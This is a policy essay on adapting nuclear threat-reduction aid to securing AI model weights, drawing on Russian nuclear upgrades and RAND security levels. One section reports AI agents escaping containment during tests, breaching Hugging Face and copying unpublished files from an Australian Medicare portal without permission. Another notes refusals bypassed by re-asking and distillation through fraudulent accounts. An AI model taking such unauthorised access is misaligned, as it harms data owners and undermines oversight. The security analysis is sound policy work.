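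China has the models, the money and the engineers. To accept help, its companies would have to show foreigners how they protect their most valuable property, and Chinese security officials would suspect espionage, probably with reason. U.S. law also bars the State Department's threat reduction office from helping China, according to the office's funding calls. Theft is also a smaller worry for developers that publish their weights. That could change, because Beijing has drafted export controls that CNAS says may mark a retreat from open-weight models. Chinese companies would then have more to protect, but that wouldn't give them more reason to accept American help.

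### Danger from the donor's own companies

The discussion so far assumes that the United States or one of its allies is the safe party, but the AI incidents of 2026 give reason to question that. Ben Hayum of CNAS writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation.

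Another incident crossed a border. In mid-June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered an old statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, without permission. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), but the government believes it did not reach personal data. OpenAI noticed on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws. About a week before that email, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person.

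OpenAI apologised later that month, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported. In October its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now watched its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

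In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia will create a regulator that can test models independently and penalise companies, require developers to report incidents, and consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that the rules will include compulsory evaluation of open models. The government has not decided the deadline for incident reports, and the main legislation will probably not pass until 2027.

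In the Medicare case, Australia had no reason to give the United States aid, as the logic of threat reduction would suggest, because OpenAI could easily afford better monitoring. Australia needed a law requiring the company to report promptly, and it is now writing one. For Australia and many other countries, the danger comes from the would-be donor, so regulation is a better answer than aid. The donor's government may not agree that there is a danger. In September President Trump told the UN that the risks of AI were vastly overblown, and he has called them a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). A Kenyan minister could fairly ask why the United States wants to send security advisers to Kenya before it sends them to its own AI companies.

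The United States may still have good reason to help other countries secure AI, despite problems of its own. It had accidents with its own nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but that did not make it pointless to guard Russian ones. American models already run on servers in other countries, where American regulators cannot station guards. Developers that are now behind will reach the worrying abilities of today's best models, many of them with fewer safety staff. Open-weight models follow the best closed models after a lag, so even countries without a developer will be able to run models with these abilities.

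The reply works better for hosts, where the danger is already present, than for later developers, where the danger is only forecast. Countries that only use AI need to be able to recognise an incident and respond to it. Australia could put together a review and question OpenAI's executives in Sydney, but a much smaller country might struggle to do the same. Some governments do want this kind of help. In September Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, in which they asked, among other things, for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Kenya, Kazakhstan, Moldova and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed the call.

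### The rocket fuel at Krasnoyarsk

A recipient may want something different by the time help arrives. In the early 1990s Russia asked the Pentagon to help it dispose of 30,000 metric tons of heptyl, a toxic fuel drained from ballistic missiles, and a larger quantity of oxidizer, the chemical the fuel burns with. The Pentagon first offered incinerators, then agreed to pay for plants that would turn the liquids into commercial products. In 1995 it hired the American company Thiokol to build the heptyl plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. By July 2002 the Pentagon had spent $95.5 million on the disposal facilities, and the heptyl plant was almost ready to start.

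By then there was hardly any fuel to put in it. Russia had been using the heptyl to launch commercial satellites and test missiles. *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002), an audit by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, reports 102 launches of heptyl-fueled rockets since 1995, which had burned about 12,500 tons. Engine tests could have burned much more.

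Nobody seems to have planned this as a swindle. When Russia asked for help, its space launches were declining and its storage tanks were filling up. Then the launch business recovered, and the fuel became more valuable to use in rockets than to send to a disposal plant. The United States helped bring this about by signing an agreement in 1993 that let Russia compete for commercial satellite launches. Russian officials had warned the Pentagon in December 1992 that some heptyl would be used for space launches, though they put the amount at only 3,000 tons.

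The Pentagon failed to notice for so long because its agreements with Russia didn't require Russia to deliver any fuel, provided no remedy if it didn't, and gave American inspectors no right to measure the fuel in Russian tanks. The Pentagon had never asked for that right. Inspectors could check the containers and railcars that the United States had supplied, but on their three inspections they matched the containers' serial numbers to a list and let Russian officials tell them what was inside. They made no inspections after June 1999.

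The Russian space agency, by then responsible for the project, did not control the fuel either. The defence ministry controlled it and kept asking when the plant would be finished while selling the heptyl. The space agency's project manager said he had learned of the sales only in December 2001. He told the auditors that the ministry deserved 75 percent of the blame for not informing the Americans sooner, and his own agency 25 percent.

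The Americans had paid for a plant whose most valuable parts might fetch $3 million as scrap, and were spending more than $197,000 a month to maintain and guard it. One can still argue that the project achieved its purpose, since most of the fuel was gone. Afterwards the two sides agreed to review such projects twice a year and to write binding commitments into their agreements. The Pentagon said it would also look into penalties, but doubted they would be good policy. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2005 that this and another failed project in Russia had cost the program almost $200 million, and that the program's management had improved since.

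An AI developer's interests could change much faster. Suppose a donor pays a start-up to keep a model with dangerous biological capabilities on isolated machines. A year later, a drug company offers a large sum for access, and the start-up connects the machines to the internet. Its need to pay staff would be a better excuse than the Russian defence ministry had. The donor would need the three things missing at Krasnoyarsk: a duty on the recipient to use the equipment as agreed, a right to inspect what the equipment protects, and some consequence for breaking the deal.

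### When a company owns the model

At Krasnoyarsk, the agency that signed the agreement and the ministry that owned the fuel were separate, but both belonged to the same state. AI usually belongs to a private company, so a government's agreement does less to guarantee access. President Nazarbayev could let American experts into the plant at Ulba, but a French president cannot simply let them into Mistral. At a data center in the Gulf, a donor might need the agreement of the developer that owns the weights, the company that owns the building and the government of the host country. Any of them could refuse, and a company that agreed could later be sold to an owner who objects.

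Liability is also harder. Only a desperate government would accept, on behalf of a private company, the terms on damage and lawsuits that Russia signed in 1992. If a donor's engineers crashed a developer's servers, the developer and its customers would want compensation. The donor would probably need insurance, or a contract limiting the developer's claims.

The law is also unclear about who pays when the model itself does damage. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thinks a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. According to HeadTopics, the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal broke no current law, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

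Tougher liability would remove some of the need for donors. The invented developer in the discussion of the premises turned down a $5 million upgrade that would have saved it only $2 million a year. If the law made it pay for the $1 billion of damage abroad as well as bear its own loss, the upgrade would save it

0.02 × ($100 million + $1 billion) = $22 million a year

and it would buy the upgrade without a donor. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If the developer were worth $150 million in all, the most the upgrade could save it would be 0.02 × $150 million, or $3 million a year, and it would again decline. So liability should work fairly well on OpenAI or Google and badly on a start-up, where a donor's money could still make the difference.

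A donor that pays is giving public money to a private business, perhaps one that competes with its own companies. American taxpayers could see why they were paying to cut up Soviet bombers, but they might find it harder to see why they should buy security for a foreign company that has just raised a few hundred million dollars. Help in kind, such as a team that tests the developer's defences and then leaves, would be easier to justify than money.

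### What is on offer at the end of 2026

The United Nations has the most detailed plan for AI capacity building, but apparently no fund to carry it out. In a 2025 report, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, and write a national strategy. Most of the money would come from voluntary contributions by governments and charities. Large technology platforms might also donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion that way would take $6 trillion to $30 trillion in transactions, so a large part of the industry would have to volunteer.

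In February 2026, UN chief António Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target for the Global AI Fund was $3 billion, which he described as less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was about to present recommendations, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN training network (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when he spoke at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may have other priorities.

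China has made more progress towards creating an institution. In July 2025 it published an action plan on AI governance that promised support for developing countries, and it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system. In August it was still working out its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

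China ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization in November. According to the blogger Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman then counted 38 founding members and said the organisation would focus on capacity building in the Global South. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an article from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China does not seem to have announced a budget for the organisation.

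The American offer is a sales program called the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026, and groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell foreign customers a complete package of chips, data centers, models and software. Nunn–Lugar spent American money on American contractors to fix a problem abroad, whereas foreign customers would pay for most of what this program sells, with some help from Washington. A package might well include good security, because the seller wants to protect its own models, but the customer would get it as part of a purchase.

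None of the three offers is mainly about protecting model weights or testing models for dangerous capabilities. The UN's offer has come closest since Guterres called in Bridgetown for common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, and for support so that every country could put them into practice. The AI safety institutes already do some joint testing, but few countries have such an institute.

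These competing offers give recipients more choice than Russia had in 1992. The Georgetown political scientist Renanah Joyce argues in the Global Research Institute's *Strengthening U.S. Security Assistance* (2025) that American military aid has worked best where the two sides' interests matched, and that Russia and China now reduce Washington's leverage by offering alternatives. The same seems to be happening with AI. Kazakhstan, the model recipient of the 1990s, was on the State Department's list for AI work, endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and is a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation. Russia and Belarus are also founding members, according to the list of signatories in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the entertainment site Supercar Blondie. Few governments with that many offers would waive their right to sue.

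### The recipients' case for control

Governments that would receive AI aid often describe their problem as dependence. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council in September that developing countries should not merely use other people's technology or receive standards they had little part in writing. In February, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, according to CNAS. Few countries could achieve that soon. Honduras, for example, launched a "sovereign" AI platform in November 2025 that it built with a California company through the state telephone company.

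A donor that tests a model only in English may miss safety faults that appear in other languages. The Gates Foundation found that leading speech recognition systems got fewer than 6 percent of words wrong in English and more than 60 percent in Yoruba, according to Gulf News. A UN scientific panel has also warned that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. People who speak these languages are in the best position to find the faults, which is a good reason to pay for evaluators in Lagos as well as in London.

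At Bridgetown, Mottley argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. Mottley also wanted every sale of a model to include a "kill switch" that would let the buyer's government cut it off in an emergency. Scanlon and Chilukuri describe other governments' fear that American companies have their own kill switch and could turn off a country's AI from abroad. They think people may exaggerate this danger, but accept that assurances from the US government will not be enough.

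A country's control over its data can make its AI systems less secure in other ways. The Emirates' rules on keeping data inside the country limited the backups available elsewhere when the strikes hit Amazon's data centers. For the most sensitive work, Scanlon and Chilukuri recommend confidential computing, which lets a government run a model on its own data without showing that data to the cloud company. It costs more than ordinary computing. It could also make misuse harder to spot, because a developer that cannot read the requests is less likely to notice someone asking for help with a weapon. A donor and a recipient would have to agree on who reads the requests and who can turn the model off before either could call the arrangement secure.

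## Security upgrades for nuclear sites and for model weights

For about twenty years, the United States paid to make Russian nuclear sites harder to steal from, and congressional auditors repeatedly reviewed what the spending achieved. Their reports are probably the best evidence on whether a donor can secure something dangerous without moving it, and can tell years later whether the security still works.

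### How an upgrade worked

The Soviet Union protected its uranium and plutonium mainly by watching people. The KGB kept nuclear workers under close surveillance, punishments were severe and the borders were closed. Much of this system ended when the state collapsed, and the sites had little security equipment to make up for it. *Securing the Bomb 2010* (Bunn, 2010) describes gaping holes in fences and buildings with no detector to catch someone carrying out bomb material in a briefcase. In the late 1990s, some guards left their posts to look for food in the forest. The Department of Energy estimated that about 603 metric tons of weapons-usable material in Russia was at risk of theft. As little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium can be enough for a bomb.

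The department responded with a program of material protection, control and accounting, which began in 1995. Protection means fences, steel doors, cameras and guards. Control limits what staff can do with the material, through measures such as badges and tamper-evident seals. Accounting is an exact inventory that lets a site notice when material is missing.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a site spent the first 6 to 12 months on quick fixes: bricking up windows, fitting stronger doors and locks, sealing containers and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled material. Over the next 18 to 24 months, the most sensitive buildings got motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory with bar codes. Most of the defences against insiders came in this later phase, even though the department considered insiders the greatest threat.

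GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) explains the designs. Teams put barriers close to the material, because a thief can get around a fence at the edge of a large site, and used several layers so that the material would still be protected if one failed. At Mayak, a large plutonium producer, they laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. The systems were less strict than American or international standards required. The department chose to defend against a lone employee or a small gang, rather than terrorists with explosives, so that its budget would cover more material.

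In the last stage, the handover, the department paid for training, manuals, warranties and spare parts, and expected the site to take over the costs gradually. Its teams graded each site on seven criteria, including whether it knew what its security cost to run, maintained its equipment and tested its own performance. Congress wanted Russia to pay for everything by January 2013 and later moved the date to 2018.

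### What the auditors found

By February 2001, the department had finished work at 81 of the 252 Russian buildings on its list and made the quick fixes at 34 more. By late 2005, full upgrades were complete at 54 percent of vulnerable buildings across the former Soviet Union, according to an earlier edition of Bunn's series, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Four years later, they were complete at 210 of roughly 250 buildings. Bunn judged that the risk of nuclear theft in Russia had fallen to a fraction of what it was a decade earlier, though he also credited Russia's economic recovery and its revived security service.

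The work took longer and cost more than the department had planned. In 1995 it expected to finish installing the systems by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 it expected the whole program to cost $2.2 billion and run until 2020. That estimate included $823 million to finish installing the systems and $712 million to help Russia support and operate them.

The official count of buildings also overstated the program's progress. At the end of fiscal 2006 the department reported that it had "secured" 175 buildings, but GAO found that 51 of them still needed the rest of their upgrades. The department had counted a building as secure once it had the quick fixes.

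Access was a constant problem. American teams wanted to enter buildings to see what was in them, design a suitable system and check that staff used it. In early 2001 they could not enter 104 of the 252 buildings, nearly all of them at nuclear weapons laboratories, and in 2003 GAO still blamed slow progress on lack of access. The department looked for substitutes, such as photographs from before and after the work, a visit by one team member, or a written statement from the site's director. These and remote video eventually allowed work at some sensitive buildings. But Russia never opened two plants that assembled and dismantled warheads, even after the Americans had shown Russian officials around the equivalent plant in Texas.

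Sites did not always use even good equipment. When GAO staff visited nine sites for the 2001 audit, they found a gate to a central storage facility open and unattended because employees did not want to use its combination locks. At another site, guards did not respond when the visitors set off the metal detectors. A third site had new containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some were empty and the material was still in the old ones.

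The worst case of neglect was a site where the department completed its upgrades in 1998 without making specific plans for upkeep. Russia then kept the Americans out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in severe disrepair, and repairs cost about $800,000. The department also bought 367 cameras to check that staff at other sites followed procedures, before the Russian atomic energy agency had agreed to them. The agency refused, and the cameras went into storage.

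### After the Americans left

The 1992 umbrella agreement lapsed in June 2013 after Russia refused to extend it, but Russia and the United States continued their work on nuclear material under a multilateral agreement from 2003. In December 2014 Russia ended nearly all of the cooperation. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes this as a response to American sanctions over Ukraine. *Nuclear Security in Russia* (Bunn and Kovchegin, 2018) adds that Washington had already suspended cooperation on nuclear energy.

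At one site, several kilometers of new fence, guard towers and sensors were unfinished when the cooperation ended. The site planned to complete them, but the Americans could not check whether it did. Russia also let a $1 million plan to move another site's guards closer to what they guarded lapse. But the last ratings were fairly encouraging. Across the 25 sites still in the program, the number of high marks for readiness to maintain their security systems had risen by about half since 2010, and low marks had fallen by about half.

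Little information about Russian nuclear security has been available since then, and *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* describes a "curtain of opacity" over it. The specialists GAO interviewed knew that Russia had improved its regulations, but not whether sites followed them, and they disagreed about whether Moscow was spending enough. Independent experts thought the sites had probably maintained their defences against outsiders and neglected those against insiders. The Russian government declined to let GAO interview anyone.

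The upgrades protected the material in the years when Russian guards were hungriest, and much of the equipment presumably still works. But the donor could check the results only while the political relationship lasted. Losing that ability may matter less for a single AI model, whose theft would be dangerous for perhaps a few years until freely available models catch up, but it matters a good deal for a developer that trains a new model every year.

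### Five levels of security for weights

Nuclear security planners start from a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a site should be able to stop. Nevo and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research institute RAND. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should withstand.

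| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Passwords, software updates |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Stronger log-ins, encryption, routine monitoring |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million | Few copies, few people with access, insider-threat program, hired attackers |
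| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated systems, strict limits on outgoing data, checks on suppliers |
| 5 | A leading state's top priority | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | Near-total isolation, purpose-built hardware, government help |

Level 3 is closest to what the Department of Energy was trying to achieve in Russia, since both are meant to defend against insiders and small groups. A developer reaches a level only if all its defences do, because an attacker will choose the weakest one.

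The leading developers describe their security in general terms, and outsiders can rarely check it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It said the controls were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That target is roughly level 3, except that it leaves out sophisticated insiders. The omission looks serious because Bunn found that insiders had carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear bomb material whose circumstances were known.

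Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends roughly RAND's security level 2 for a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. The company did not say it had reached level 4.

Credible public prices for levels 4 and 5 are hard to find. Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was not yet possible and would need new research and help from national security agencies. Some of the cost would not appear in a security budget, because researchers work more slowly on machines cut off from the internet.

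### From the vault to the server

Several nuclear measures have an obvious equivalent at an AI developer, but the resemblance is weaker for guards and inventories.

| Nuclear site | AI developer | How well it maps |
|---|---|---|
| Moving material into fewer buildings | Deleting spare copies of the weights | Well |
| Vault | Access-controlled storage | Well for stored copies, badly for copies in use |
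| Two-person rule | A second employee's approval before anyone exports the file | Well |
| Radiation detector at the exit | Limit and alarm on outgoing data | Fairly well |
| Personnel checks | Insider-threat program | Fairly well, where the law allows it |
| Guard force | Round-the-clock network monitoring | Badly |
| Inventory of the material | None | No counterpart |

Plutonium can sit under concrete for years without anyone using it, but a developer that sells access to a model has to keep its weights loaded on many chips all day, which makes them harder to secure. Security measures also slow down the developer's staff, so they face the same temptation to relax them as the workers at the Russian site with the open gate.

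Radiation detectors have a better equivalent because weights are bulky. Suppose a developer's model is an 800-gigabyte file, and the developer lets no more than one megabyte per second leave the servers that hold it, which is enough for a lot of text. The time needed to copy the file out is

800,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

A thief who used only a tenth of the limit, to hide the stolen data among the answers sent to customers, would need about three months. Compressing the file would shorten both times. Slow theft is the remaining weakness. Bunn saw the same weakness in Russian plants that processed nuclear material in bulk, where an employee might take a little at a time and the accounting rules did not require the statistics that would reveal it.

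The Americans wanted guards stationed close to the nuclear material so they could catch a thief who was still trying to get through a steel door. A team monitoring model weights can cut off an intruder's connection, but it usually cannot arrest someone in another country, who can try again the next day. Personnel checks are also harder for AI companies. Many Russian nuclear workers lived in closed cities watched by the security services, whereas AI engineers change jobs often and may work from home, and privacy law may restrict what an employer can ask about them.

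An inventory can't show that someone has copied model weights, because the original file is still there. The developer can log who opens the file, but a capable intruder may avoid or alter the log. Software also needs more upkeep than a fence. Some of the American cameras in Russia were obsolete by 2014, but only after many years of use, whereas a newly discovered flaw can make a server vulnerable overnight.

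A donor can help protect a model without handling its weights, by using a dummy file of the same size to design and test the defences. Nuclear security upgrades did not have this advantage, because an American team needed to know what was in a Russian building before it could design the right protection. The AI developer would still have to show outsiders where its defences were weak, which it might not like.

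### Eighteen months at an invented developer

A hypothetical developer outside the United States has 200 employees and operating costs of $80 million a year. It has trained an 800-gigabyte model that is somewhat behind the frontier. Seventy employees can copy the weights, which are stored in nine places, and nobody monitors the network at night, so the developer's security is at about level 1.

The donor first hires a team to try to steal a dummy file, and the team succeeds within days. The developer spends the next six months on quick fixes. It deletes six of the nine copies of the weights, cuts the number of people with access from seventy to twelve, gives all staff physical security keys for logging in, and requires two people to approve any export. These steps need little new equipment, though researchers who lose access will complain.

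Over the following twelve months, the developer makes slower changes. It moves the model to separate servers, limits outgoing data, hires six security engineers and sets up an insider-threat program, which includes investigating unusual access and promptly closing the accounts of people who leave. Then a different team tries to steal the dummy file. At invented but plausible prices, the whole project might cost $3.2 million: $400,000 for the two tests, $500,000 for the quick fixes, $300,000 for equipment, $1.2 million for the engineers, $600,000 for round-the-clock monitoring and $200,000 for the insider-threat program. That is more than the $2 million the State Department offered in 2024 for a pilot and workshops together.

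This should get the developer securely to level 2 and, if the second team fails, perhaps to level 3. Level 4 is out of reach because the developer rents its chips from a cloud company whose hardware and staff it cannot inspect, and a hundred specialists working for a state would have a year to find a way in. After six months, a donor would be tempted to announce that the developer was "secured", which is the mistake the Department of Energy made with its 51 buildings.

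Maintaining this security would cost about $2 million a year for the engineers, the monitoring and an annual test. That is 2.5 percent of the developer's operating costs, within the 1 to 3 percent that Bunn thought effective security would cost a large commercial nuclear facility. Even if the developer can afford this, it may stop paying once the donor has gone. The case for aid was that the developer would not buy enough security by itself, because much of the benefit goes to other people. The same problem applies to upkeep if it costs the developer more than it saves.

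The donor could reduce this problem by favoring measures that are cheap to maintain, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, and by paying part of the running costs for longer. It could also ask the host government to make the measures compulsory, or ask large customers to insist on them. Otherwise security will probably weaken gradually. Bunn and Kovchegin warn that complacency weakens nuclear security over time, especially in organisations under pressure to do more with less, and young AI companies are nearly always under that pressure.

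### How a donor could tell whether it worked

Bunn distinguishes between a program's inputs, such as money and staff, its outputs, such as upgraded buildings and trained guards, and its outcome, a lower chance of theft. Officials tend to report outputs because they are easy to count. A manager judged by the number of sites with radiation detectors has a reason to install them quickly and not worry much about whether anyone can use them.

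Trying to measure too much can also fail. In 1997 the Department of Energy asked one of its laboratories for a way to measure how well the Russian systems worked. The laboratory proposed a scheme covering 30 elements of security, which the department dropped as too complicated and time-consuming. After the 2007 audit, the department adopted GAO's recommendation to track how well sites were preparing to maintain their systems.

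The easiest security check for an AI developer is certification. An auditor compares the company's procedures with a published standard, such as ISO 27001, and issues a certificate that customers recognise. Certification is useful for finding missing procedures, but less useful for judging whether a criminal gang could get in, because an engineer may ignore even an excellent written policy on access.

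Independent attack tests come closer to measuring the outcome. American nuclear sites hold exercises in which a mock force attacks the real guards, sometimes with laser-tag weapons, and these have often exposed serious weaknesses in systems that looked good on paper. One test proves only so much, though. Suppose half of all developers have weak defences, and a hired team breaks into a weak developer 60 percent of the time and never into a strong one. For a developer that has passed *n* independent tests,

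chance that it is weak = 0.4ⁿ ÷ (0.4ⁿ + 1)

After one pass the chance is still 29 percent, and after three it is 6 percent. This holds only if the tests are independent, so the donor should vary the teams and methods and run some tests unannounced.

For the same reason, a donor learns little about a developer's security by counting trainings. If weak and strong developers are equally likely to send people to a workshop, learning that a developer sent twenty employees leaves the chance that it is weak at 50 percent. Training may still do some good, but a donor would have to measure its effect another way, such as by checking whether staff now report suspicious messages.

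Repeat inspection matters most after funding ends. The contract could give the donor the right to test the developer's security a year after the work ends and to withhold part of the payment until the developer passes. The Department of Energy used a weaker version of this at sensitive Russian sites, paying for work only after it received the agreed evidence. A developer could still refuse the test and forgo the money, but the donor could treat the refusal as a possible sign that security had lapsed.

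### The state of the donors' own laboratories

The objection that the most likely donor should start with its own AI companies applies to theft as well as to escaped agents. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system and a former Google employee charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. It argues that American companies cannot hold off Chinese state hackers without government help, and reports that some experts think today's commercial products cannot protect any internet-connected system from them.

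The US government is still working out what to recommend at home. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly have introduced a bill that would direct the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI, including model weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. An American adviser who recommended level 4 abroad would be asking for security that no American company has publicly shown it can achieve.

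Levels 2 and 3 would be easier to pass on, because they consist mainly of measures that banks and large technology companies already know how to take. A donor can teach these measures without knowing how to stop state espionage.

The objection is stronger as an argument about priorities. A state that can steal a frontier model from a company in California has little need for a weaker one from a company abroad, so upgrading security at the hypothetical developer would mostly protect against criminals and insiders. That protection is still useful, because a gang that could not break into Google might be able to break into a start-up. But good security engineers are scarce. If the donor sent six of them abroad while its own leading laboratories were short of staff, it could easily lose more than it gained, so it would do better to pay for hiring and training engineers in the recipient's country.

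## Why a file that can be copied is not a stockpile

A donor might spend eighteen months and a few million dollars helping a developer secure its model well enough that a criminal gang would struggle to steal it. This makes the world safer only if the gang cannot get something equally good elsewhere. That condition was rarely in doubt for Russia's bomb-grade uranium, which is hard to find and very hard to make, but it is often in doubt for model weights. This weakens the premise that a holder can contain the danger by securing what it has.

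### Uranium and weights compared

Five properties made nuclear material worth guarding. Model weights have these properties only in part. The chips that models run on have them more fully, so some people would rather guard the chips.

| Property | Enriched uranium | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Until other developers catch up | Yes, though companies sell millions |
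| Hard to make | Yes | First copy only | Yes |
| Countable | Yes, by weight | Hardly | Yes, one by one |
| Missed when stolen | Yes, if the site keeps good accounts | No | Yes |
| Gone when destroyed | Yes | Only if no copy survives | Yes |

It takes an enormous amount of computation to produce the first copy of a frontier model and almost none to produce the second. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A one-gigabit line, which many offices have, carries a billion bits a second, so the time needed to copy the model is

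8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

Real models are about this big. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The same line would transfer it in about 1 hour 40 minutes. A limit on outgoing data can lengthen the transfer to days, but a patient thief still gets the whole model, and the developer still has its own copy.

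The original program's first task, destroying stockpiles, hardly carries over to AI because a model can be copied. When the United States bought the uranium at the Ulba plant and flew it out of Kazakhstan, it knew what it had bought, and nobody could steal that uranium from the plant anymore. Buying a dangerous model from a failing start-up would achieve nothing if a copy remained. The donor would have to trust that the founders, their former employees and their cloud company had kept none, because no inspection can prove it.

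Quantity also matters less for model weights than for uranium. Someone with one kilogram of highly enriched uranium needs perhaps 24 more for a bomb, whereas one complete copy of a model is as dangerous as a hundred if the thief has the chips to run it. Weights are easier to guard in two respects. Half a file is nearly useless, and a thief cannot complete it with part of another developer's model, whereas uranium stolen from different sites can be combined. Weights also become less dangerous over time because free models catch up within months, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

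### How a capability spreads without theft

The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to publish the weights, which it cannot take back afterwards. Built-in safeguards barely slowed the testers in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Better security at Z.ai could have protected GLM-5.3 during those two weeks, but not afterwards.

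A donor could ask recipients to stop publishing open models, but they would have good reasons to refuse. They can run an open model privately, adapt it and keep using it if the developer stops offering it. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an older study from the U.S. Commerce Department, even counted access to open models as an American interest, because developing countries that can use American ones might use fewer from rival states.

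Distillation, or training on another model's answers, needs only a customer account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic later accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude, and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent distillation, because the answers are what the developer sells.

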